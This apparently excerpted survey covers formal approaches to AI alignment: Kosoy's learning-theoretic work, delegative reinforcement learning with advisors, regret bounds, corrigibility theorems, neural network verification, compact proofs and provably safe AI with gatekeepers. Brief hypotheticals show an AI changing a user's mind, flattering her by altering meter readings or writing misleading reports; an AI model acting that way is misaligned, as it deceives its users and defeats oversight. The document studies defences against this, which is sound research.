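The proposal aims to solve several of the problems above. The user's values would be about what happens in the universe, so clean readings from a broken meter would not satisfy them. The AI would infer those values from the user as she was before it began to influence her, so it would gain nothing by changing her mind. Kosoy warns that during this inference the AI could confuse the user with another creature in the room, such as a fly, so the room would need to be controlled.

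She also defines success. Under *Criterion A*, an AI is approximately aligned if it comes close to maximising the user's expected utility, calculated from the user's own beliefs. The criterion uses these beliefs rather than more accurate ones because a user deciding which AI to run can only judge by what she believes. An AI that starts from her beliefs and gathers more evidence can still make better decisions than she would. But errors in her beliefs carry over to the criterion. If the head of the waterworks were wrongly certain that nothing could harm the aquifer, the risky system would score a perfect 100.

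Most of this is conjectural. Kosoy calls the approach informal, and the specification defines what to maximise but includes no practical algorithm for doing so. The third step depends on extending the unfinished work on inferring utility functions to people, who are not perfect agents. It is also unclear whether to model people as agents who see themselves as part of the physical universe. The framework for such agents originally could not represent a wish that some computation not run, so an AI built on it would have ignored any such wish. In a later review of her own article, Kosoy called this by far the biggest issue with the framework and pointed to a proposed solution.

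The AI's beliefs need a guarantee too. An AI might come to accept a hypothesis that the user would reject, for instance that it is living in a simulation, as in Christiano's argument against Solomonoff induction. Kosoy's informal *Physicalist Agreement Conjecture*, if true, would rule this out. It states that two agents of the right kind in the same universe, with similar initial beliefs and mostly the same evidence, will end up with similar beliefs. She argues that anyone simulating the AI's surroundings would also have to simulate the user, whom the AI is watching, so the user should take the hypothesis about as seriously as the AI does. A crude simulation of the user might still fool the AI, so she suggests making the test for agents loose enough to accept crude copies.

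By the standard she set in 2017, Physicalist Superimitation is a plan for producing an alignment conjecture and not yet a conjecture itself. Too many of its terms are undefined for anyone to say what would refute it. Her next step would be an exact model with completely unrealistic assumptions, which researchers could then relax.

### Whether "aligned" has a formal definition to find

All this work assumes that there is something exact to define. The 2019 thread contains a long argument about this, which began when a participant asked whether anyone believed that catastrophe was nearly inevitable without proof-level guarantees. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, did. He thought the main obstacle was that researchers had no rigorous way to express the idea that a physical system can "want" something. Once they had one, he expected that a team of experts could produce the proofs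 in a year or two. They would design the AI to satisfy the definition from the outset, as programmers do when they write a sorting program.

The questioner doubted that notions such as "deception", "aligned" and "want" have clean formal definitions that would allow a perfect test. Extreme cases are easy to recognise but borderline ones are unclear, so testing is feasible and proof is very difficult. Wentworth answered that proofs matter mainly as evidence of understanding. Engineers routinely make a beam twice as strong as it needs to be, but nobody knows which number to double to make an AI safer. Both agreed that they were repeating the dispute about realism about rationality.

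The doubt about clean definitions is plausible, but it is a stronger objection to a perfect test than to a theorem. A theorem can use a condition stricter than the ordinary notion, as long as everything that meets it is a clear case. The waterworks could require that the AI have no means of affecting the meters. That would forbid some harmless repairs, but no system that met the condition could flatter the user by altering the readings. It could still flatter her in other ways, such as by writing misleading reports. A list of forbidden methods includes only those its author thought of, so a general definition is valuable because it would cover the others too.

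Another participant pointed out that translating "running this AI will be beneficial" into mathematics is itself informal and error-prone. People can become confident in the translation only if many competent researchers look for flaws and find none, and those researchers could examine the AI's design in the same way without a proof. A formal definition gives them much less to examine than a whole AI, but the proof might be expensive, and an AI designed to permit one might be less competitive. The participant thought it too early to say which approach was better.

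Some advocates of a mathematical approach did not expect a direct proof that an AI will be beneficial. One hoped instead for proofs of supporting claims, such as limits on certain kinds of error a learning system can make.

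## What has been proved about idealised learning agents

Researchers have proved several limits of this kind, mostly for purely theoretical learners. The theorems take the goal as given, either as a reward function or as a set of requirements, and show that a learner pursues that goal well or avoids disaster while learning. They all assume something about the world or about the help available to the learner, because no learner does well in every environment.

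### Two buttons

In a discussion of her 2018 agenda, Kosoy described a panel with two buttons, A and B. One sends whoever presses it to Heaven and the other to Hell, and nothing indicates which is which. Anyone who hasn't pressed a button within a minute goes to Hell.

This adds a deadline to the earlier example of the two swapped actions, and the same argument applies. The learner's chances of pressing A and of pressing B add up to at most 1, so in at least one of the two possible environments it loses at least half of the attainable reward. The argument holds however the learner works, so unlimited computing power would not help. The worst-case loss grows with the number of buttons. If only one of a hundred leads to Heaven, the learner loses at least 99% of the attainable reward in some environment.

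Most guarantees in reinforcement learning exclude traps. As Kosoy explains, some assume that the environment has none. Others divide time into episodes, and either reset the world after each one or leave lasting damage from earlier episodes out of the regret calculation. Algorithms with episodic guarantees keep exploring at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter, which is acceptable in a video game but not in surgery.

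Kosoy also wondered whether the real world is favourable in some way that a theorem could assume. She speculated that people avoid traps largely because a single person or a small group can rarely do anything that ruins everyone. One critic replied that people dealt with ozone-destroying chemicals, and have so far avoided nuclear war, by thinking rather than by trial and error. The critic would not trust an algorithm that was safe only in a favourable world. Kosoy answered that people already know enough to see that nuclear war is a bad idea without starting one. She wanted to describe the environments in which a learner can always find out about a trap before reaching it, but she was not sure that such a description would add anything to the claim that the learner succeeds. Her other approach was to give the learner somebody to ask.

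### Learning which actions are safe from an advisor

In Delegative Reinforcement Learning, the setting of her 2019 theorem, the learner at each step either acts itself or delegates to an advisor and watches. The advisor, as before, never steps into a trap and takes the best long-term action with some small fixed probability, here more than ε. If there are no traps, even an advisor that acts at random meets these conditions, and a learner that always delegated to it would do badly. The theorem is interesting because the learner ends up doing much better than its advisor.

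Each of the *N* candidates on the learner's list describes both how the world responds to actions and how the advisor behaves. The learner starts by giving them equal probability, and then works as follows:

1. Pick a candidate at random according to current beliefs, and follow that candidate's best policy for *L* steps.
2. Before each action, check it against every remaining candidate. If any of them implies that the advisor would never take that action in the present state, delegate.
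3. After each step, revise the probabilities by Bayes' rule and discard any candidate whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

The advisor never enters a trap, so an action it sometimes takes is not a trap. As long as the true candidate is still on the list, every action that passes the check is safe. Discarding unlikely candidates allows the learner to take calculated risks. Otherwise, one far-fetched candidate could keep it delegating for a very long time.

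Let *h* = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the learner looks. Kosoy proves that its regret, averaged over the candidates and scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is at most a constant times

η*N* + τ/*L* + √(*L* ln *N* / (*h*η)) + (*L* ln *N* / (*h*η²)) × (1/ε + number of actions).

The terms correspond to different ways of losing reward:

- η*N* limits the chance that the learner wrongly discards the true candidate.
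- τ/*L* is the cost of changing plans every *L* steps, where τ measures how expensive a mistake can be without being fatal.
- The square root is the reward lost by following the wrong candidate's plan while learning.
- The last term is the cost of delegating, which is larger if the advisor rarely takes the best action.

A lower threshold η reduces the chance of discarding the truth but increases the losses from learning and delegating. If *L* grows as the fourth root of *h* and η shrinks at the same rate, all four terms shrink in proportion to *h*^(−1/4), which is why the final bound contains a fourth root.

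The proof works by counting information. The learner starts with uncertainty ln *N* about which candidate is true, and it can never learn more than that. It delegates only when its remaining candidates disagree about what the advisor might do, so each time it watches the advisor it gains, on average, information at least proportional to ηε. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most about ln *N*/(ηε). A similar argument limits the reward lost by following wrong plans, because whenever a wrong plan earns less than the right one, the rewards are evidence about which candidate is true.

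For the worst candidate on the list, the bound is roughly proportional to *N*^1.5 × *h*^(−1/4), where *N* is the number of candidates and *h* is how far ahead the learner looks. Making the list a hundred times as long makes the bound a thousand times as large, and the learner would have to look a trillion times as far ahead to return the bound to its original size.

Suppose that the two-button example now has no deadline, and that the learner loses only the reward it misses while waiting. At each step the advisor presses the right button with probability 0.1, and it never presses the wrong one. The learner delegates until the advisor presses a button. The chance that it has learned nothing after 44 steps is 0.9⁴⁴, or about 1%. It waits nine steps on average, so its regret is about nine, whether it looks a thousand steps ahead or a million. Without the advisor, it would lose half of the total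 reward in one of the two environments.

The result depends on the advisor never making a fatal mistake. If the advisor also presses the wrong button with probability 0.001 at each step, its first press is wrong about 1% of the time, so the learner loses about 1% of the attainable reward however far ahead it looks.

### Whether an advisor can stay reliable

The theorem assumes that the advisor behaves this well in every state, including states that only the AI would bring about. A critic of the 2018 agenda asked why anyone should expect such an advisor to exist. To know which of the AI's actions are catastrophic, the advisor might have to understand much of the AI's model of the world.

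Kosoy granted that an advisor who acts sensibly alone might not do so when working with an AI. Even an AI that behaved exactly like the advisor would not share its reasoning, so the advisor could not take over a half-finished plan. She suggested that the advisor keep a diary of its reasoning, which the theory would treat as part of the environment. An AI that learned to act like the advisor would also write in the diary, and the advisor could read it before taking over.

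The critic then imagined an AI that plans to build a nuclear reactor but whose advisor does not understand reactors. The AI could write the plan in the diary first, but the critic thought this amounted to requiring the AI to be transparent. Kosoy replied that transparency would not require a separate technique, because the advisor would not build a reactor without having seen an explanation of how reactors work, and so the AI would not do so either.

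This helps only if the advisor can tell a correct explanation from a persuasive wrong one. If a misleading entry could get the advisor to build a disastrous reactor, the advisor does not meet the theorem's conditions. Kosoy also assumed that writing in the diary has no side effects on the world, which is doubtful if a person reads the diary and acts on it. She offered an informal sketch of the idea and hoped for a formal analysis.

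### Doing as well as a mentor

A less demanding goal is for the AI to be nearly as safe as the person it asks for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) treat the payoff at each step as the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the chance of avoiding it altogether is the product of the payoffs. Small risks add up under this measure, as in the example of a thousand towns each running the same slightly risky system, so the total regret must shrink towards zero, not just the regret per step.

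Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. However, if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that can be learned in the standard setting, which has no catastrophes, their algorithm brings both the total regret and the rate of asking towards zero as the horizon grows. In later work, they say the agent should avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does, so the mentor's own risk sets the standard. That risk might be large when a person is supervising an unfamiliar technology, and it is unclear whether human judgement belongs to a class simple enough to learn.

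Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, get a different kind of safety by making the agent cautious. The agent assigns a probability to each world-model in a possibly infinite list. At each step it takes the most probable models until their total probability reaches a threshold β, then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of those models. It compares this worst-case value with what it thinks a mentor might achieve, and defers to the mentor if the mentor's value is sufficiently higher. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring goes to zero.

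The safety theorem covers any event that has never happened before and is simple enough to compute. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause such an event. The designers do not need to describe the event or know that it is bad.

The proof constructs a copy of the true world-model that makes the same predictions until the event happens, after which every reward is zero. No evidence from before the event can therefore favour the true model over the copy. If β is close enough to 1, the copy stays among the models that the agent considers. An action that causes the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

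Let *w* be the probability that the agent initially gives to the true model, and let *c* be the copy's initial probability divided by *w*. The chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (*c* × *w*).

If *c* and *w* are both one in a thousand, β must be at least 0.99999999 to keep this below 1%. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act for a while at the start would in effect raise *w*.

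The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent will not cause a new kind of disaster, but it will not be the first to cure a disease either. It can still outperform its mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth ½, the agent learns to favour the better one. But Kosoy wants an aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI systems, and that defence would probably have no precedent.

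The agent is also impractical unless its set of models is very simple. The result about matching the mentor holds only in the limit, with no bound on how long this takes. The theorems also assume that the set includes the true world. Cohen and Hutter call this assumption innocuous when the set contains every world that a computer program could simulate, but it is much stronger for a learner with limited computing power.

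### When the true world is not on the list

A learner can usually work only with hypotheses simpler than itself, but the world contains more complicated things, including other learners. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may not belong to the class, and if Bob uses such a strategy, Alice's assumption about him is false. An AI and its user could be in the same position when they are learning about each other.

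The usual response is to assume nothing about the world and compare the learner with the best strategy in a given class. This has worked well for prediction, but it often fails for agents that act. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites a family of environments in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

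Kosoy's alternative, *infra-Bayesianism*, uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world. An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over the outcomes of each action. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of distributions, and an adversary may choose any member of the set at every step, taking into account everything that has happened so far. The value of an action is its expected reward under the worst distribution in its set. If *V* is the value of the best action under the true hypothesis, regret over *T* steps is

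*T* × *V* − expected total reward.

Suppose a delivery firm's AI chooses between a back road and a motorway each morning. Under a true hypothesis in its class, the van arrives on time with probability 0.6 by the back road and somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9 by the motorway, depending on other drivers, whose behaviour the hypothesis leaves open. The back road guarantees 0.6 and the motorway only 0.4, so over 1,000 days a learner with low regret is on time about 600 times or more. If the motorway's probability happened to be 0.9 every day, always taking it would have meant arriving on time about 900 times, but the shortfall of 300 would not count as regret unless the class also contained a sharper true hypothesis that guaranteed 0.9. The learner has to do about as well as the best guarantee that any true hypothesis in its class provides.

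In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy proved regret bounds for the *bandit* problem, a simple case in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and its choices have no lasting effects. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a much broader class of decisions. For worlds with finitely many states that restart after each episode, they reduced the growth of regret from *T*^(2/3) to √*T*, where *T* is now the number of episodes. Ignoring constants and other factors, this reduces regret after a million episodes from 10,000 to 1,000. Their upper and lower bounds do not match, but they are close enough to determine which classes of hypotheses allow regret to grow no faster than *T* raised to some fixed power less than 1.

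These results cover worlds that are too complicated to describe, but not traps. A hypothesis has to hold in every round, whatever the learner did earlier. If one mistake could make all later rewards zero, a true hypothesis must allow a reward of zero in every round. The guaranteed value *V* is then zero, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. Covering irreversible harm would require combining this theory with one like Delegative Reinforcement Learning.

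### The cost of computing

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, but Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient one for a particular case. In that case, the possible choices and the possible outcomes each form a ball, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating a choice to its average outcome. The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of the problem. Its regret is about √*T*, which no algorithm can improve on by more than logarithmic factors.

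A simpler version of the learner keeps track of a region of outcomes that it treats as possible, and picks the choice with the best worst case within that region. It repeats this choice for a block of *n* rounds and then checks the average outcome. If the average lies inside the region, the block adds only about √*n* to the regret. If it lies outside, the block may add as much as *n*, but the learner then enlarges the region by at least a constant factor, which can happen only about log *n* times. Over a million rounds, blocks of 10,000 rounds keep the regret to roughly 10,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The better version ends a block as soon as the evidence against the region is strong enough, which reduces the regret to about 1,000.

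Small changes make the problem NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm for it exists unless P = NP. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions) instead of a ball, or if the choices form a general shape with flat faces. In these cases, finding the best choice is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best choice is easy but learning is still hard.

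Learning can also be hard outside the infra-Bayesian setting. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that if traps are possible, even approximating the policy that is best on average over a short list of simple hypotheses is NP-hard. It also describes a world without traps in which the learner has to guess a password and finds out whether it was right only after entering the last digit. A password of 30 binary digits is short, but there are about a billion to try, so a world with a short description can still take a long time to learn.

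AI may help prove such theorems in future, as it did in the work on robust bandits. Kosoy and Pathak proved the hardness results and the weaker bound mostly by themselves. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, then used their notes to improve the bound to √*T*. Kosoy has been less confident that her programme will reach a solution in time than that it will reach one at all, and such help could speed it up.

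### Theorems about alignment with given values

Other researchers have proved theorems whose conclusions use the word "aligned" or a similar term. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024), Berdoz and Wattenhofer consider an AI that makes decisions for a society. They define alignment in terms of social welfare, which combines the utilities of the society's members. A policy is *probably approximately aligned* if, with high probability, it achieves close to the greatest attainable welfare. They show that such policies exist if the AI has a sufficiently accurate model of how society responds to its actions. Because this condition is hard to meet, they also propose restricting an AI to actions that it can verify will not be destructive. Kosoy's objections about unrealistic models apply especially strongly here, since people react to whoever governs them.

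Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, studies *corrigibility*, the disposition to accept correction and shutdown. The agent has five reward functions instead of one, covering deference to people, preserving their access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. They are weighted so that the task can never outweigh the four safety functions. Nayebi proves a bound on the probability that the agent violates any of the safety properties, even if it has learned each function slightly wrongly and plans slightly imperfectly. With this approach, nobody has to write down everything a person values, but somebody still has to supply functions that measure deference, truthfulness and impact correctly. The average error in learning the functions must also be small, a condition that is hard to meet when the agent may encounter situations unlike its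 training.

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) uses a large collection of specific requirements instead of one objective. For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit collisions in hazardous situations and another might measure how closely the car imitates people on ordinary roads. Each requirement has a distribution of situations, a score for how badly the system does in each, and a maximum acceptable average score. Doing very well on one requirement cannot make up for failing another. The paper calls this framework *Aligned-PAC learning*, after a standard theory of learning from examples, and studies whether a system that meets the requirements used in training also meets new ones drawn from the same population.

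They prove that an evaluator can estimate the gap between performance on the training requirements and on the whole population to within *e*, with a probability of error of at most *d*, using on the order of log(1/*d*)/*e*² fresh examples and the same order of fresh requirements. In the worst case, no method can do better by more than a constant factor, so halving *e* takes four times as much evaluation.

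A simpler test gives a pass or a fail. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and an evaluator wants to detect any system that exceeds the acceptable score by more than 0.05 on more than 1% of requirements. Drawing 922 new requirements and testing the system on 139 examples of each, about 128,000 in all, is enough. A system this bad has at most a 1% chance of passing every requirement. The chance that a system which passes is good also depends on how common bad systems are, so it may not be 99%.

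This theorem applies to any fixed system, including the largest trained networks, and nobody has to understand how the system works. But it covers only the population of requirements that the evaluator samples from, so a system can pass and still fail in use if it meets a situation those requirements leave out. Rare disasters can also have little effect on an average. A system that poisons one aquifer in a thousand exceeds an acceptable score of zero by only 0.001, far less than the margin of 0.05. Reducing the margin to 0.001 would take about 347,000 examples of each requirement.

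Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give a training method that meets all the training requirements if some model can meet them with room to spare and ordinary training can find a good enough model however the requirements are weighted. They leave open when success on the training requirements extends to new requirements, which is also the main question about networks trained by gradient descent.

| Result | Property proved | Main assumptions | Distance from a system anyone could build |
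|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, 2019 | Low regret with limited delegation, despite traps | Short list of possible worlds, known reward function, advisor who never enters a trap | Very far, because no short list includes the real world |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Nearly as safe as the mentor, with ever rarer questions | Mentor's policy belongs to a learnable class | Unclear, because human judgement may not belong to such a class |
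| Cohen and Hutter | Probably never causes an unprecedented event by itself | True world is on the list, enough pessimism | Very far, because the algorithm is impractical except for very simple lists |
| Appel and Kosoy | Low regret when hypotheses describe only part of the world | Some hypothesis is true as far as it goes, no lasting harm between rounds | Far, because the algorithm is not efficient |
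| Kosoy and Pathak | The same, with an efficient algorithm | Linear problem with ball-shaped sets of choices and outcomes | The algorithm is efficient, but the problem is far simpler than the real world |
| Berdoz and Wattenhofer | Close to the greatest attainable social welfare | Accurate model of society, agreed measure of welfare | Very far, because nobody has such a model |
| Nayebi | Bounded probability of violating corrigibility | Five nearly correct reward functions, nearly optimal planning | Depends on whether anyone can supply the functions |
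| Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua | Badly misaligned systems rarely pass the evaluation | Requirements represent what people want, fresh independent samples | Usable on existing systems, but only for the requirements sampled |

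## Proofs about a finished system's weights and its effects

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's evaluation relies on sampling and does not use the network's weights. A proof that uses the weights can also cover inputs that nobody sampled. For some simple properties, software now finds such proofs automatically. Extending these proofs from a network's outputs to the effects of those outputs requires a mathematical description of the world.

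### A proof by hand for two neurons

*Neural network verification* starts with a region of inputs and a property that the output should have for every input in that region. The verifier uses the limits on the inputs to calculate limits on the first layer, then the second, and so on up to the output. If the final limits are too loose to establish the property, it splits the problem into cases and repeats the calculation for each one.

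Suppose the waterworks uses a tiny network to control the acidity of its water. The input *x* is the amount by which the measured pH exceeds its target, and it lies between −1 and 1. One neuron sets the dose of acid and the other sets the dose of alkali:

acid = max(0, 2*x*), alkali = max(0, −*x*), total dose = acid + alkali.

The engineers want a proof that the total dose never exceeds 2.5.

1. Since *x* is between −1 and 1, the acid dose is between 0 and 2 and the alkali dose is between 0 and 1.
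2. Adding the two upper limits gives a total of at most 3. This is more than 2.5, so the verifier has neither proved the property nor found an input that breaks it.
3. The verifier splits the region at zero. If *x* is zero or more, the alkali dose is 0 and the total is at most 2. If *x* is zero or less, the acid dose is 0 and the total is at most 1.

The total therefore never exceeds 2. The first limit was loose because it allowed for both chemicals at full strength at once, which never happens. More sophisticated verifiers avoid some of this looseness by tracking how each neuron depends on the input. When *x* is between −1 and 1, the acid dose is never above the line *x* + 1, and the alkali dose is never above (1 − *x*)/2. So the total is at most 1.5 + *x*/2, which is never more than 2, and the verifier doesn't need to split the region.

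In deeper networks even these straight-line limits become loose, and splitting takes much more computation. Each neuron that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases, so fifty such neurons could produce about a quadrillion. Good verifiers rule out most cases in large groups, but no known method is fast on every network.

### What verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with case splitting. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others.

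The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. Each of its 18 problems was to determine whether any limited change to a particular image could alter its classification. The number of pixels that could change ranged from one to all of them, depending on the problem. α,β-CROWN proved in all 18 cases that no allowed change could alter the classification.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove things about it. The competition also included two vision transformers, which belong to the same family of designs as language models but have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties of these networks. Each property was that changing every pixel value by up to 1/255 would not change the network's answer. The benchmark excluded the easiest cases, so the 200 were harder than usual.

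Another verifier, ACT, claimed to have proved all 200. It may have done so, but the designers had also removed most of the cases for which they could find counterexamples, so a faulty verifier that always answered "proved" could have got the same score. The organisers penalised ACT for ten answers on other benchmarks.

Verifiers do better on small networks with few inputs. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. The first attempts to verify these networks took from seconds to days per problem, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

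The benchmark closest to language uses small classifiers meant to recognise certain kinds of sentence, such as a user asking whether a chatbot is human. A separate model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the same answer throughout a box containing the lists for several paraphrases. The two best verifiers proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. The proofs do not cover the model that produces the lists, and a new paraphrase might fall outside the box.

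Nobody can verify a language model by trying all its inputs, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of ten fragments. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that practical verification needs a set of inputs with a structure that the verifier can exploit, such as all the strings that fit a simple grammar.

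Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but Ladner and colleagues' figures suggest that training for stronger guarantees lowers accuracy. One classifier of small photographs was right on 83.5% of test images, and provably stayed right on 66.0% when every pixel value could change by up to 2/255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

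Verifiers can also be wrong. Most assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a property that holds by a small margin in exact arithmetic may fail when the network runs. Verifiers have bugs too, and even α,β-CROWN received one penalty. The organisers want every verifier to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

Most of these image properties require the system to give the same answer for all images close to one that somebody has already labelled. This avoids defining what a stop sign looks like, but it leaves out every image not close to a labelled one.

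### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved limits on a network's accuracy over all possible inputs. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one layer and one attention head, the component that sets how much weight each number gets. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of inputs.

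Running a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Adding a fifth number to the input would multiply the number of possible inputs by 64. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs by working out how the networks compute the answer. They found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, then copies the numbers it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates what it copies.

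They used this understanding to design 102 proof strategies. Each consists of a calculation on the weights and a general argument that, for any weights, the result is never higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the calculation on a particular network therefore gives a proven lower bound on its accuracy. The general argument is short, so the whole proof is about as long as the calculation.

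| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate the network into parts and check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to shorten the calculation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder treatment of errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof further lowers that guarantee much more, because no explanation fits the weights perfectly and the proof has to assume the worst possible value for whatever the explanation leaves out.

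These leftover terms add up quickly. Suppose the correct answer leads its nearest rival by 1, and a hundred unexplained terms each raise or lower that lead by 0.03. If the directions are random, the total change is typically about 0.3, so the network almost always answers correctly. In the worst case, every term lowers the lead, for a total drop of 3, and the rival wins. Without information about the directions, a proof must allow for this case, so it cannot rule out a wrong answer. Gross and colleagues call such terms structureless errors and consider them a key challenge because they compound through the network. One response is to assume that the errors mostly cancel, but the result is then no longer a strict proof.

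Researchers have since applied the method to transformers that perform modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around like a clock) and related operations. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that these proofs gave useful limits, and that more detailed explanations gave better ones. The paper explores whether *crosscoders*, which break a network's internal activity into simpler features, could make the method more general. If researchers had a procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof, they could use it on any network that has a crosscoder. The paper does not give such a proof, and part of the attention mechanism remains to be understood.

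So far, compact proofs have been more useful for testing explanations than for establishing safety. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes them as a test of explanations, because a simple and accurate explanation should give a short proof with a tight bound. Using one as a safety guarantee would require a formula for good behaviour and a distribution of inputs. Both are obvious when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but not when an AI is advising the head of the waterworks.

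### From outputs to effects

Even a perfect proof about a network's outputs leaves open what those outputs do. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues describe a family of approaches that aim to close this gap with three components:

- A *world model* describes how the AI's surroundings respond to its actions.
- A *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable.
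- A *verifier* produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, such as an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

A guarantee of this kind is possible for the controller at the waterworks. Suppose the world model is that each unit of acid lowers the pH by 0.25 before the next reading, each unit of alkali raises it by 0.25, and everything else shifts it by at most 0.25. The specification is that the pH always stays within 1 of its target.

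If *x* is between 0 and 1, the acid halves it and other influences then move it by at most 0.25, so the next value is between −0.25 and 0.75. If *x* is between −1 and 0, the alkali moves it a quarter of the way to 0 and other influences again move it by at most 0.25, so the next value is between −1 and 0.25. In both cases the next pH is also within the permitted range, so a pH that starts there stays there for ever. The proof works one step at a time, like the proof for the sorting program. It also shows that *x* stays between −1 and 1, which the proof about the total dose had to assume.

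But the new proof has its own assumptions. They could fail if a factory upstream discharged waste that shifted the pH by 0.5, or if somebody connected the alkali tank to the acid pump. The proof also assumes that the meter is accurate, because the meter reading is the controller's only input.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and to err on the side of caution where possible, but they do not require it to be complete. A more cautious model makes guarantees harder to prove. If the engineers allowed for outside influences of up to 0.3 instead of 0.25, the pH could fall from 1 below its target to 1.05 below, and the guarantee would no longer follow. For an AI that gives people advice, a cautious model might have to allow that a reader could do almost anything after reading a reply. Hardly any useful reply would be provably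 safe under such a model.

### Whether anyone can model enough of the world

In 2023, physicist Max Tegmark and computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the stronger claim that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark suggests outlawing AGI that lacks quantitative safety limits, just as it is illegal to sell drugs without them.

He offers a small example as evidence that the idea is feasible. A network learns to add numbers, and an automated method analyzes it and writes a Python program that does the same thing. A proof in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, then establishes that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones the network never saw in training. An engineer could run the program in place of the network without having to prove anything about the weights. This works well for addition,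 which has a short algorithm and an exact specification, but it is much less clear that it could work for everything a language model does.

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology, unlike software, have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the initial state of the world, which would be very hard to get. Dickson adds that engineers have understood these limits for decades. Chip designers, for example, prove smaller parts of a design correct but still use randomised tests on the larger design.

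In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but drew a different conclusion. He accepted that the limited use of formal methods is some evidence of serious obstacles. But he thought the past was a poor guide because people will probably face much more powerful adversaries over the next decade and AI systems will become much better at mathematics. These are reasons to expect proofs to become more valuable and easier to produce, but neither development would provide the missing data about the world.

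Another defence claims that if a system is safe, a proof of its safety exists. It appeals to Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that anything true in every situation satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. But a system may be safe in the actual world and unsafe in another situation that satisfies the same axioms. The waterworks, for example, may be safe only because the factory upstream will never discharge its waste. Unless that fact follows from the axioms, they can't be used to prove that the system is safe.

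Dickson's objection is strongest for biology. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that some proposals for proving biological safety would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since the function of much human RNA is still unknown. By contrast, a world model for the pH of a tank needs only a few numbers, which engineers can monitor. The objection therefore still allows proofs about systems that affect the world in a few well-understood ways. It is a much bigger problem for proving that a general-purpose AI will not harm people.

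### ARIA's change of plan

The largest test of these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. Dalrymple led it at first. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would help build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a *gatekeeper*, a system that checks the AI's actions against a specification.

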